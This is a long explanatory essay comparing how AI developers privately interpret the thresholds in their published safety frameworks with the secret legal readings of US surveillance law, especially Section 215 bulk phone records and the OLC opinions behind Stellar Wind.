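# Private interpretation of AI safety commitments compared with secret legal readings of surveillance law

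## What are secret readings of surveillance law, and what are AI safety commitments?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities in its models would require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Much in these documents depends on the meaning of words like "significantly" and "meaningful", which the company that wrote them decides case by case.

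The history of US surveillance law looks similar. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers and a closed court gave ordinary words in public statutes secret meanings, which intelligence agencies relied on for years. Leaks, lawsuits and official disclosures later revealed much of this, so there is a well-documented case to compare with the AI one.

### How a public law gets a secret meaning

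*The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein, 2016), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, defines law as any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. Such a law is secret if the government withholds it from the public, even if some members of Congress have seen it, because legislators have little reason to challenge a law when voters can't see them do it. A published statute can therefore have secret law attached to it, if the government hides the authoritative interpretation that officials follow.

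A secret reading starts with an elastic term in a statute, a word such as "relevant" whose ordinary meaning sets no clear limit. An agency wants to do something that the statute does not plainly allow. Its lawyers work out a reading of the term that would allow it, and they take that reading to a court or legal office with the authority to accept it. Once that body accepts, the agency can act, and the government classifies the opinion. The statute's wording stays the same, so a citizen who looks it up draws the ordinary conclusion, which is now wrong.

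Two bodies accepted most of these secret readings. One was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on government requests for intelligence surveillance, usually in secret and after hearing only the government's side. Before 2001 it decided individual applications. Afterwards, Goitein found, it also began to issue opinions, almost all of them classified, that set the legal terms for whole programs of mass surveillance.

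The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), in the Justice Department, tells the rest of the executive branch what the law permits. Its advice binds executive agencies as a court order would, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *New Report* (2016). Human Rights Watch (2017) cites the example of Stellar Wind, in which the government under President George W. Bush used secret OLC memos to justify collecting Americans' international communications without a warrant.

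The best-known secret reading concerns Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. The FISC secretly read it to cover vast quantities of irrelevant records, as long as relevant ones were probably among them. On that basis, the National Security Agency collected US phone records in bulk from 2006 to 2015.

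The government has disputed the label "secret law". According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, the Justice Department argued that one withheld OLC memo was private legal advice and therefore not law, even if agencies relied on it and acted consistently with it. Senator Ron Wyden answered that the department had not denied that the memo was inconsistent with the public's understanding of the law. If agencies follow a memo that citizens cannot read, citizens no longer know what the government thinks it may do, whatever the memo's formal status.

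Secrecy about a rule is also different from secrecy about an operation. An agency that conceals what "relevant" means is hiding the standard for every later case as well as the current one, whereas the name of a wiretap target is a fact about only one case. Goitein considers secret law worse than other government secrets because it is general and durable. The distinction applies fairly easily to AI companies. A developer has good reason not to publish the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but that doesn't justify hiding what score it would regard as dangerous.

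### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks require the developer to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, and the safeguard requirement specifies what those safeguards must be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties security and safeguard requirements to a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices, meaning people with basic technical training in a relevant field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must have security controls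 that meet its High standard. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must also have safeguards against misuse that meet a High standard.

Those safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for malicious users, or limiting who gets access. OpenAI gives these as examples and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. The framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no comparable figure for "sufficiently".

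OpenAI's process for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold starts with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached it. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. The scores are only part of the decision, because OpenAI's framework also calls for "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation under the oversight of a board committee.

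A determination is a developer's formal decision that a model has or has not reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability, which falls short of a determination. A determination can also go beyond what test results show. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

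Some safeguard requirements are firmer than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a weapons threshold close to OpenAI's. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Beside the threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining filters that block dangerous exchanges. A second column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone.

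### From voluntary pledges to partial legal force

The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first that September. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its own framework in December.

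Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, signed commitments that the UK and South Korea had negotiated. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the terms. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep risks below that level.

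Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve and capability thresholds in nine, so a company can have a safety framework without setting a capability threshold.

In an international review of AI safety research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that most of these risk management efforts were still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions were starting to make them legal requirements. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice under its AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk.

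New laws have led AI companies to address voluntary commitments and legal compliance in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic (2026) was still describing its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a voluntary framework" in December, and the policy leaves SB 53's definitions to separate compliance documents. Judging whether a company has read a commitment too generously therefore requires first checking which document it is in. Such a reading may disappoint the people who relied on the commitment, and may also be unlawful if the document has legal force.

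### Applying, interpreting, amending and breaking a rule

Complaints that a company "changed its rules" or "ignored its own policy" often treat four different acts as one. An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates the differences. A rule in its published framework requires Larkfield to switch on a strict biology filter before releasing a model that significantly helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. To test a model, Larkfield gives volunteers a harmless stand-in task. With only the internet, 30 in 100 succeed.

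*Applying.* With Larkfield's new model, 75 in 100 volunteers succeed. Nobody doubts that going from 30 to 75 is significant help, so Larkfield determines that the model has reached the threshold and switches on the filter. The company has applied the rule to a new fact without changing what the rule means.

*Interpreting.* With the next model, a smaller one, 40 in 100 succeed. The word "significantly" does not make clear whether that counts. Larkfield's head of safety writes an internal memo saying that help is significant when it raises the success rate by at least half, which here means to 45 in 100. Larkfield releases the model without the filter, and the framework's wording stays the same. The memo also applies to later models, so one that scores 44 the following year will be released without the filter too. If Larkfield had previously treated any clear gain as significant, the memo is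 a reinterpretation, a change in what people take a text to require while its words stay the same. Interpretation does not always loosen a commitment. If the memo had set the threshold at 35, Larkfield would have added the filter.

Suppose Larkfield instead amends the published rule, replacing "significantly helps" with "raises the success rate by at least half", and posts the new version with a date. The model that scored 40 still goes out without the filter, as it did under the memo, but now anyone can compare the two versions of the rule and object.

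Larkfield *breaks* its commitment if a model scores 75, its own officers agree that the model has reached the threshold, and the company releases it without the filter anyway because a rival launched that week.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell a loose interpretation from a plain breach. The public sees a release with no filter but may not see the score or the memo. A critic who thinks 40 is obviously significant will call the release a violation, and Larkfield will answer that it followed its policy. They can't properly argue about who is right until Larkfield's interpretation is public.

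In practice, one event can involve a missed requirement, a doubtful reading and a rewrite, and a developer can choose to report all of it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several shortfalls, which it keeps in a dated log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of model tests three days after a three-month interval ended. Anthropic listed this as a failure to meet the full letter of the policy, called the definition of the interval ambiguous, then amended the policy to clarify the definition and lengthen the interval to six months. It had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without changing the policy, although it conceded that an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring a change. In that case it acted on one reading and disclosed it afterwards. Anthropic judged the safety risk minimal in every instance,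 and a three-day delay is indeed minor.

Anthropic's current rules treat amending, violating and interpreting its commitments separately. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board must approve amendments, and the company must publish them and record them in a change log. Staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously if they wish. A single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must give the reasoning behind its conclusions about risk, which will reveal some interpretations, but the policy doesn't require a public log of interpretations as it does for amendments.

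The question is whether AI developers' internal readings of their safety commitments secretly widen what they may do, as secret readings of the law widened surveillance. An episode counts as a case only if the company followed a reading that permits something the published words, in their ordinary sense, would have ruled out, and outsiders had no way of seeing that reading at the time. A withheld test score does not qualify by itself, and neither does a private reading that makes a rule stricter. A published amendment that guts a safeguard may do more damage than a secret reading, but it does not qualify because people can see it.

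## How did the word "relevant" come to cover nearly every American's phone records?

Under Section 215, certain phone companies had to give the National Security Agency (NSA) nearly all their call records every day. These records, known as metadata, showed the numbers at each end of a call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said.

The NSA began gathering phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and government lawyers turned to Section 215 as a legal basis more than four years later. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes what they did. The Board is an independent agency inside the executive branch, and its members had access to classified court opinions.

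### The words Congress wrote

Congress passed the first version of the business records provision in 1998. It let the FBI ask the FISC for records from four kinds of business, such as phone carriers and car rental firms. The FBI had to offer "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits in 2001. The FBI could now ask for "any tangible things" from anyone, as long as it wanted them for an authorized investigation.

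In March 2006 Congress tightened the provision again. Each application now needed a statement of facts giving the court reasonable grounds to think that the items were "relevant to an authorized investigation". A threat assessment, which is a preliminary inquiry that the FBI can open without any particular facts to justify it, did not count as such an investigation. Congress also limited the FBI to things that a court could order someone to produce by other means, such as a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors use to gather evidence before they bring charges.

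Congress added the word "relevant" to Section 215 as a restriction but did not define it. While legislators argued over the new wording, executive branch lawyers were working out how to use the same section to authorize the NSA's phone records program. The government had classified both the program and the plan, so neither came up in the public debate.

### Two programs, one opinion

The court had already accepted a similar reading for a different program. In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata in bulk, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails. The government had applied under a different surveillance provision, which was written for devices that record the numbers a phone dials and also required relevance to an investigation. Kollar-Kotelly accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would bear directly on terrorism. She found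 all of it relevant anyway, because the NSA had to collect on a large scale to find that small part, and she deferred to the senior officials who had explained why they wanted it. She did limit the NSA to collecting from channels relatively likely to carry messages of counterterrorism interest.

The phone companies had been supplying records without a court order. They grew uneasy in December 2005, when the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails. By early 2006, reporters at *USA Today* were also looking into the phone records. The government decided to seek an order compelling the companies to cooperate. Its legal memorandum, dated May 23, 2006, relied heavily on the 2004 decision. Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. In ten pages he recited the findings Section 215 required and set rules for handling the records, but he wrote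 no opinion explaining why the records were relevant.

The Board later listed what the government's lawyers had left out of their memorandum. The lawyers did not discuss how the internet program had covered selected channels, while this one would take in nearly everything. Section 215 called for the FBI to receive the records, but these would go to the NSA. The companies would have to hand over new records every day for 90 days, and the lawyers cited nothing in the statute that allowed an order for records that did not yet exist. A separate privacy law barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a Section 215 order. The court heard only from the government, so no opposing lawyer could raise any of this.

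### From some records to all records

The government published its full argument only after the program leaked. The U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a white paper that the Obama administration released that August, contains essentially the reasoning of the 2006 memorandum with more case law behind it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Terrorists use phones, so records of some of their calls are somewhere in the phone companies' data. Those records are relevant to terrorism investigations.
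2. Nobody can pick them out in advance. A call between two unknown numbers looks like any other until an analyst finds a chain of calls linking it to a suspect. The chain may run through old calls and through several companies' networks.
3. To trace such chains, the NSA needs the whole set of records in one place, and needs to keep it for years.
4. When courts enforce demands for documents, they treat material as relevant if it could lead to useful evidence. They sometimes allow a demand for an entire archive when searching all of it is the only feasible way to find the important items.
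5. The whole set of phone records is therefore relevant.

One can accept that the NSA needs a large archive to trace chains of calls and still deny that every record in it is relevant. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board called the argument circular, because it made all records relevant on the ground that the government had built a tool that worked by collecting all records. On that logic, the Board wrote, the only limit on collection would be the government's technical capacity to take in and sift information. Terrorists also open bank accounts, rent cars, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, so by the same reasoning a good enough search tool would make everyone's records of those activities relevant too.

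The U.S. government argued that phone records are different because they connect to one another, so an analyst can discover an unknown person by following the connections. Medical files and library loans do not link people in that way, so a court might well refuse to let the government collect them in bulk. This limit is real but fairly weak. It would not obviously protect bank transfers, which also link one person to another. It also depends on what kind of analysis the government finds useful, whereas the statute required facts tying the records to an investigation. According to the Board, the government's applications offered two such facts, that terrorists communicate by telephone and that finding their connections requires bulk collection. Both would have been equally true of any investigation of any terrorist group.

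### What one phone number could reach

The government mainly emphasized how little of the archive anyone looked at. Under the court's rules, an analyst could search only from a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with a terrorist group. The search returned the numbers in contact with the seed (one hop), the numbers in contact with those (two hops), and the numbers in contact with that second group (three hops). The internet program had stopped at two hops. The government asked for a third, arguing that phone calls, unlike spam emails, do not reach large numbers of people at once.

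Three hops from a single number can reach hundreds of thousands of others. Suppose that every number has 75 contacts that have not already appeared in the search. The first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 (75 × 75), and the third 421,875 (75 × 75 × 75), which the Board gave as "over 420,000 telephone numbers". This is a count of telephone numbers, though it is often quoted as a count of people. One person may have several numbers, and many numbers belong to businesses. Assuming 75 new contacts each time also inflates the figure, since friends and relatives tend to call the same people. But a single call to a busy shop or a customer service line could add thousands of numbers at the next hop.

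In 2012 the court approved an automated version. The NSA's system periodically searched all approved seeds without waiting for an analyst and put the results in a separate database, which the agency called the corporate store. The NSA used a little under 300 seeds that year. At 421,875 numbers each, 300 seeds would put about 127 million numbers in the store, which matches the Board's estimate of more than 120 million. This calculation assumes that no two seeds share contacts, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. Analysts could search the corporate store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even starting from the number of someone under no suspicion, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches.

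The U.S. government wrote that analysts only ever saw a "tiny fraction" of the records. That may well be true, and it is compatible with the Board's estimate, which covers all the records analysts were free to search. But the relevance requirement governed what the government could collect, so analysts' restraint in searching did not make the other records relevant.

### Seven years without a written reason

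The court renewed the program roughly every 90 days. By August 2013 fourteen judges had signed 34 renewals, and none had written an opinion explaining how bulk phone records met the relevance standard. The only full written explanation was in the government's own applications. The court did issue an opinion in December 2008, but it concerned how Section 215 fitted with the privacy law that the government's lawyers had left out in 2006.

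The NSA also interpreted the court's conditions generously. The orders restricted searches of "archived" data to approved seeds. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated alert system had been comparing newly arriving records against nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had been approved. The NSA explained that it had taken the restriction to apply only after the records reached the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity" and would make compliance with the rule "merely optional". For about six months he required the NSA to get the court's permission for each number it searched, but he allowed collection to continue. The Board found no bad faith. The episode shows that the court could reject a reading once it learned of it, but the alert system had run for more than two years under the court's orders before the government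 reported it.

Some legislators knew about the program and tried to warn the public without revealing it. In 2010 Senator Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that "relevant" was "an incredibly broad standard". He said it could let the government collect personal information on large numbers of law-abiding Americans. In May 2011, as Congress prepared to extend Section 215 for another four years, Wyden and Senator Mark Udall told the Senate that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, and that Americans would be angry or alarmed to find out how. Classification rules prevented them from saying which words they meant or how the government was using them. Congress passed the extension that month, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House.

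*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that before 2013, news organizations had reported on bulk collection of phone metadata and people had gone to court over it. But the U.S. government acknowledged that the court's conclusion about Section 215 "was classified and not publicly known". A citizen who believed the press reports could have read the statute and still assumed that the program had some other legal basis, or none.

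On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* revealed the program, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Judge Claire Eagan granted the next renewal in July, after a hearing at which only government lawyers and witnesses appeared. On August 29, she issued the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013). No judge of the court had written out the reasoning for the phone records program until this opinion, which came more than seven years after Howard's order and twelve weeks after the leak.

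Congress had not defined "relevant", so Eagan gave the word its ordinary meaning, under which information was relevant if it had "some bearing" on an investigation. The law that police use to get phone records in criminal cases demands specific facts and records that are "relevant and material". Section 215 required neither specific facts nor materiality, which in her view left a "low statutory hurdle". She reasoned that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the data and analysts could find them only by searching all of it, so all of it was relevant "out of necessity". She added that she would not have approved the collection without strict rules on how the NSA handled the records afterwards.

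Eagan reached that conclusion differently from the government. The white paper relies on a specialized legal sense of "relevant", which Congress supposedly borrowed from the law of subpoenas. Eagan, who said she had not reviewed the white paper, started from the word's everyday sense. It is a little awkward that the reading's two main defenders, writing in the same month, disagreed about what kind of meaning the word had.

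### The best case for the government

The government had serious arguments for its reading, and the strongest probably came from cases on grand jury subpoenas. Judges rarely block these subpoenas as irrelevant. Under a 1991 Supreme Court ruling, they uphold one unless there is no reasonable possibility that the category of material will produce relevant information, and they do not review each document. One appeals court made a doctor under investigation for fraud hand over more than 15,000 patient files. Another upheld a demand for records of all money transfers over $1,000 from a Western Union office in Kansas City, although many of the senders were innocent. Congress had tied Section 215 to what a grand jury could obtain, so the government could plausibly argue that the same generous standard applied. It also argued that preventing attacks by unknown people requires a broader search than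 investigating a past crime.

The legislative history also helps the government here. In 2006 Congress had before it a Senate bill that would have required a link between the records and a suspected foreign agent, or someone in contact with one. It passed the looser wording instead, and several members complained at the time about how loose it was.

The U.S. government conceded that none of the subpoena cases involved collection on this scale, and that they did not show a court would routinely allow it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the cases differed in kind as well as size. In every case, something about the particular investigation singled out the records. The doctor was himself a suspect. Investigators had evidence that drug dealers were sending money through that Western Union office, and even so the judges suggested ways for the trial court to narrow the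 demand. In a securities case, the regulator demanded a law firm's account records for all of its roughly 150 clients, but it had already linked 42 of them to the investigation, and it suspected the firm as well. With the phone records, the government knew in advance that virtually none would have anything to do with terrorism. The Board seems right. The cases support demanding a large set of records when there is some reason to suspect that particular set, but the government was asking for phone records from the whole country without such a reason.

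Defenders also point to the number of judges who approved the program. Unlike a grand jury subpoena, Section 215 required a judge's consent before any collection, and fourteen judges gave it. Phone companies could challenge the orders, and Eagan noted in August 2013 that none had. In December 2013 a federal trial judge in New York also accepted the government's reading, after hearing from the program's opponents. That ruling is better evidence for the reading than the fourteen approvals, because the FISC judges had heard only the government and had given no reasons until Eagan's opinion. Former FISC judges told the Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual surveillance requests, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them rule on new programs.

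The last argument is that Congress approved the reading. When legislators re-enact a law without changing it, courts presume that they knew how judges or agencies had interpreted it and agreed. Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Before each vote, the executive branch gave the intelligence committees a classified paper on the program and encouraged them to share it with every member. The paper described the program's scale fairly openly, stating that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls within the United States. Eagan concluded that every member had known about the program or could have known, so Congress had ratified the court's interpretation.

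However, members had no judicial interpretation to read, because the court had not written one. The paper was five pages long and contained no legal analysis. Members had to read it in a secure room, could not copy it and had to leave their notes behind. Their personal staff could not get the necessary clearance, so a member outside the relevant committees could consult only the officials who ran the program. The Board found that the House committee did not pass the paper on to the full House in 2011, which is hard to reconcile with Eagan's account. The argument is strongest for the committee members, who had received the court's order and the government's application, but it hardly applies to a typical member of the House in 2011.

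### The reading outside the secret court

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. Relevance was one of several grounds. The majority also found that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. In its applications, the government listed several terrorist organizations and declared all the phone records relevant to every investigation of them, although Congress had written "an authorized investigation" in the singular. The 2006 memorandum had not mentioned the other grounds, which were the daily supply of future records, the NSA's role in place of the FBI's, and the privacy law. The majority accepted that officials had acted in good faith throughout.

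The two dissenters were Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, both former Justice Department lawyers. Brand thought the government's reading was at least reasonable and preferred to leave the legal question to the courts. Cook also disagreed with the majority about the program's value, and thought it helped investigators decide quickly which leads to drop. Despite the split, the Board's chairman told the House Judiciary Committee that members had agreed unanimously on ten of their twelve recommendations (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*).

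The majority could not identify "a single instance" in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The NSA produced 277 reports in the first three years, containing about 2,900 phone numbers, but the majority found that these leads largely duplicated what the FBI could learn by other means. The program's other main use was to show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators' time.

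That finding matters for the legal argument as well as for policy, because the court had called the whole archive relevant on the ground that the NSA needed it to find terrorists. A poor record does not refute this outright, since the statute required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, and officials in 2006 could not know how the program would turn out. But the government renewed its application for years by claiming the same need, and that claim became harder to defend with each year that passed without a clear success.

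The decisive ruling came in May 2015, when the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, unanimously reversed a trial judge and held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued within days of the first *Guardian* article. Earlier challengers of secret surveillance had struggled to prove that the government had collected anything of theirs, but the leaked order was addressed to Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer. The judges reasoned that Congress had required the records to be relevant to an existing investigation, while the government wanted them because they might become relevant to a later one. They also rejected the claim that Congress had approved the government's reading by extending the law, because many members and the public had not known about it.

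The panel did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution. It also declined to stop the collection at once, since Section 215 was due to expire on June 1 and Congress was already debating a replacement. The following month, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act to end bulk collection.

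## How did the Office of Legal Counsel authorize surveillance in secret?

Before the FISC approved the phone records program in 2006, OLC provided its legal support. Collecting the records was one part of a larger secret program, code-named Stellar Wind, in which the NSA also intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant. For Stellar Wind's first nineteen months, only one OLC lawyer knew about it, and he wrote the opinions defending it.

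### Why agencies follow OLC, and how it protects them

Since 1789 the attorney general has had a duty to advise the president and the heads of departments on the law. Modern attorneys general have delegated most of this work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which has about two dozen lawyers under a Senate-confirmed political appointee. No statute makes OLC's advice binding on every agency, but agencies follow it by long custom and because the Justice Department would have to defend in court anything they did against it. The president can overrule OLC, and judges don't have to follow its advice. But a secret program may never come before a judge, because the people it affects don't know they have anything to sue over.

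An OLC opinion also makes officials hard to prosecute. The Justice Department brings federal criminal cases, so it would have to charge someone for conduct it had called lawful. The accused would have a good defense. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after its members told them they had a right to refuse. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said the department would not prosecute CIA interrogators who had acted in good faith within OLC's advice, even though OLC had withdrawn that advice. Jack Goldsmith, who led the office in 2003 and 2004, wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that it could hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards". But an opinion protects only the conduct it covers, so it matters whether the lawyer got the facts right.

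### One lawyer's opinion

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get a FISC order for most intelligence wiretapping inside the United States and made wiretapping without legal authority a crime. President Bush authorized Stellar Wind without such orders on October 4, 2001. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program's legality on the day he first learned of it.

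Most of the public account of what followed comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the inspectors general of five agencies wrote on Congress's orders. No law required Attorney General John Ashcroft to sign the program's authorizations. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told investigators that Ashcroft's signature would reassure the NSA and the companies that cooperated, and that for "purely political considerations" it would help if Congress or an inspector general later examined the program.

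The president personally decided which lawyers and other non-operational staff could know about Stellar Wind. Until May 2003, only three people in the Justice Department outside the FBI knew of it: Ashcroft, OLC deputy John Yoo, and the department's counsel for intelligence policy. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of Yoo's work on it from the press after both had left the department. Ashcroft asked for clearance for his chief of staff and the deputy attorney general but did not get it.

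Yoo finished his first opinion on the surveillance program itself almost a month after the program began. In *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists*, Yoo (2001) told Ashcroft that the memorandum had not gone through "the usual editing and review process" because of secrecy and time pressure. He admitted that the surveillance would probably not meet FISA's standards. The act required the government to identify a target and the places it would monitor, but the president had approved much broader surveillance.

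Yoo got around this by arguing that FISA did not limit the president. In his view, the Constitution gave the president an inherent power to search without a warrant to protect national security. Courts try to read statutes in ways that do not conflict with the Constitution. So unless Congress had clearly said it meant to restrict that power, he argued, FISA had to be read as a "safe harbor," under which surveillance with a court order was presumptively lawful but surveillance without one could be lawful too. That left only the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, and Yoo thought the need to prevent another attack made these searches reasonable.

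A published presidential order, Executive Order 12333, also restricted surveillance of Americans. Yoo argued that Americans who took part in international terrorism were not engaged in "domestic" activities, even if they talked only to each other inside the country. As a fallback, he argued that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and need not tell the public. The order could therefore remain published and unchanged after it had stopped applying to the program.

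Yoo's conclusion that the searches were reasonable depended on a continuing threat, so OLC reviewed a new threat assessment about every 45 days. At first, the CIA analysts who drafted the assessments did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph on terrorists' ability and intention to attack again. He recalled first getting this paragraph from a senior White House official. If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, CIA lawyers asked for more threat information. Staff who later worked on the assessments called them the "scary memos". The threat was real, and analysts told investigators that the evidence for it was overwhelming, but people who wanted the program renewed were helping to write the factual record on which OLC judged it.

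Before 2006, the FISC's presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew of the program. In 2002 Yoo wrote a 22-page letter to the new presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, explaining why the department considered the program lawful. He acknowledged that it clashed with FISA, according to the Benton Institute's *Classified 2002 Letter on NSA Eavesdropping Is Made Public*.

### What the second readers found

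Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, to replace him as adviser on the program. Goldsmith became head of OLC that October. Philbin had to persuade the vice president's counsel, David Addington, to let Goldsmith see the program. Philbin and Goldsmith found three serious faults in Yoo's work.

Yoo had claimed that Congress never clearly restricted the president's power to conduct national security searches. But he did not mention FISA's section on war, which lets the president order surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. Congress had evidently considered wartime surveillance and limited it, so it is difficult to argue that the act did not address the subject.

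Yoo had also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A lawyer arguing that a president may disregard a statute would be expected to address the case. Because Yoo did not, his readers could not judge any answer he might have had.

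The third fault was that Yoo had inaccurately described some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions could not show that those activities were legal. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the program on a "misimpression" of them. Goldsmith and Philbin could find this error only because they knew how the program worked, whereas a law professor with a copy of FISA could have found the other two quickly.

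The Offices of Inspectors General reported that the Justice Department's watchdog had concluded that relying on one lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate" and had contributed to an analysis that was "at a minimum" factually flawed. OLC gave up part of the legal argument in January 2009, when its acting head, Steven Bradbury, wrote that Yoo's claim about the missing clear statement was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

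### The hospital visit

Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House about their doubts in December 2003, but advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program until they had finished their review. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on March 4, 2004, and his deputy, James Comey, took over his powers. The next day Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter stating that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey reread the opinions and concluded that they did not. On March 9 Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would risk "thousands" of lives by refusing to recertify the program.

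On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with a renewal for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft explained his legal objections, then told the visitors that he was not the attorney general at that moment and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

President Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. In the new document, Bush asserted that his powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA. Gonzales told Goldsmith that the president had interpreted the law and that the Justice Department should not contradict him. Goldsmith accepted this and advised Comey in a one-page memo that the president's determination bound the whole executive branch, including the attorney general's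 office.

Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, each drafted a letter of resignation. Mueller told President Bush on March 12 that he was considering resigning if the FBI had to continue without the attorney general's approval. On March 17 Bush changed some of the activities and stopped others that the lawyers thought illegal. He had already overruled the legal advice once, so he probably acted more out of concern about losing his senior law enforcement officials than out of deference to OLC.

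According to an NSA inspector general's draft report that leaked in 2013, the main activity to stop was the bulk collection of internet metadata. The NSA resumed it four months later under an order from Judge Kollar-Kotelly.

### The replacement opinion

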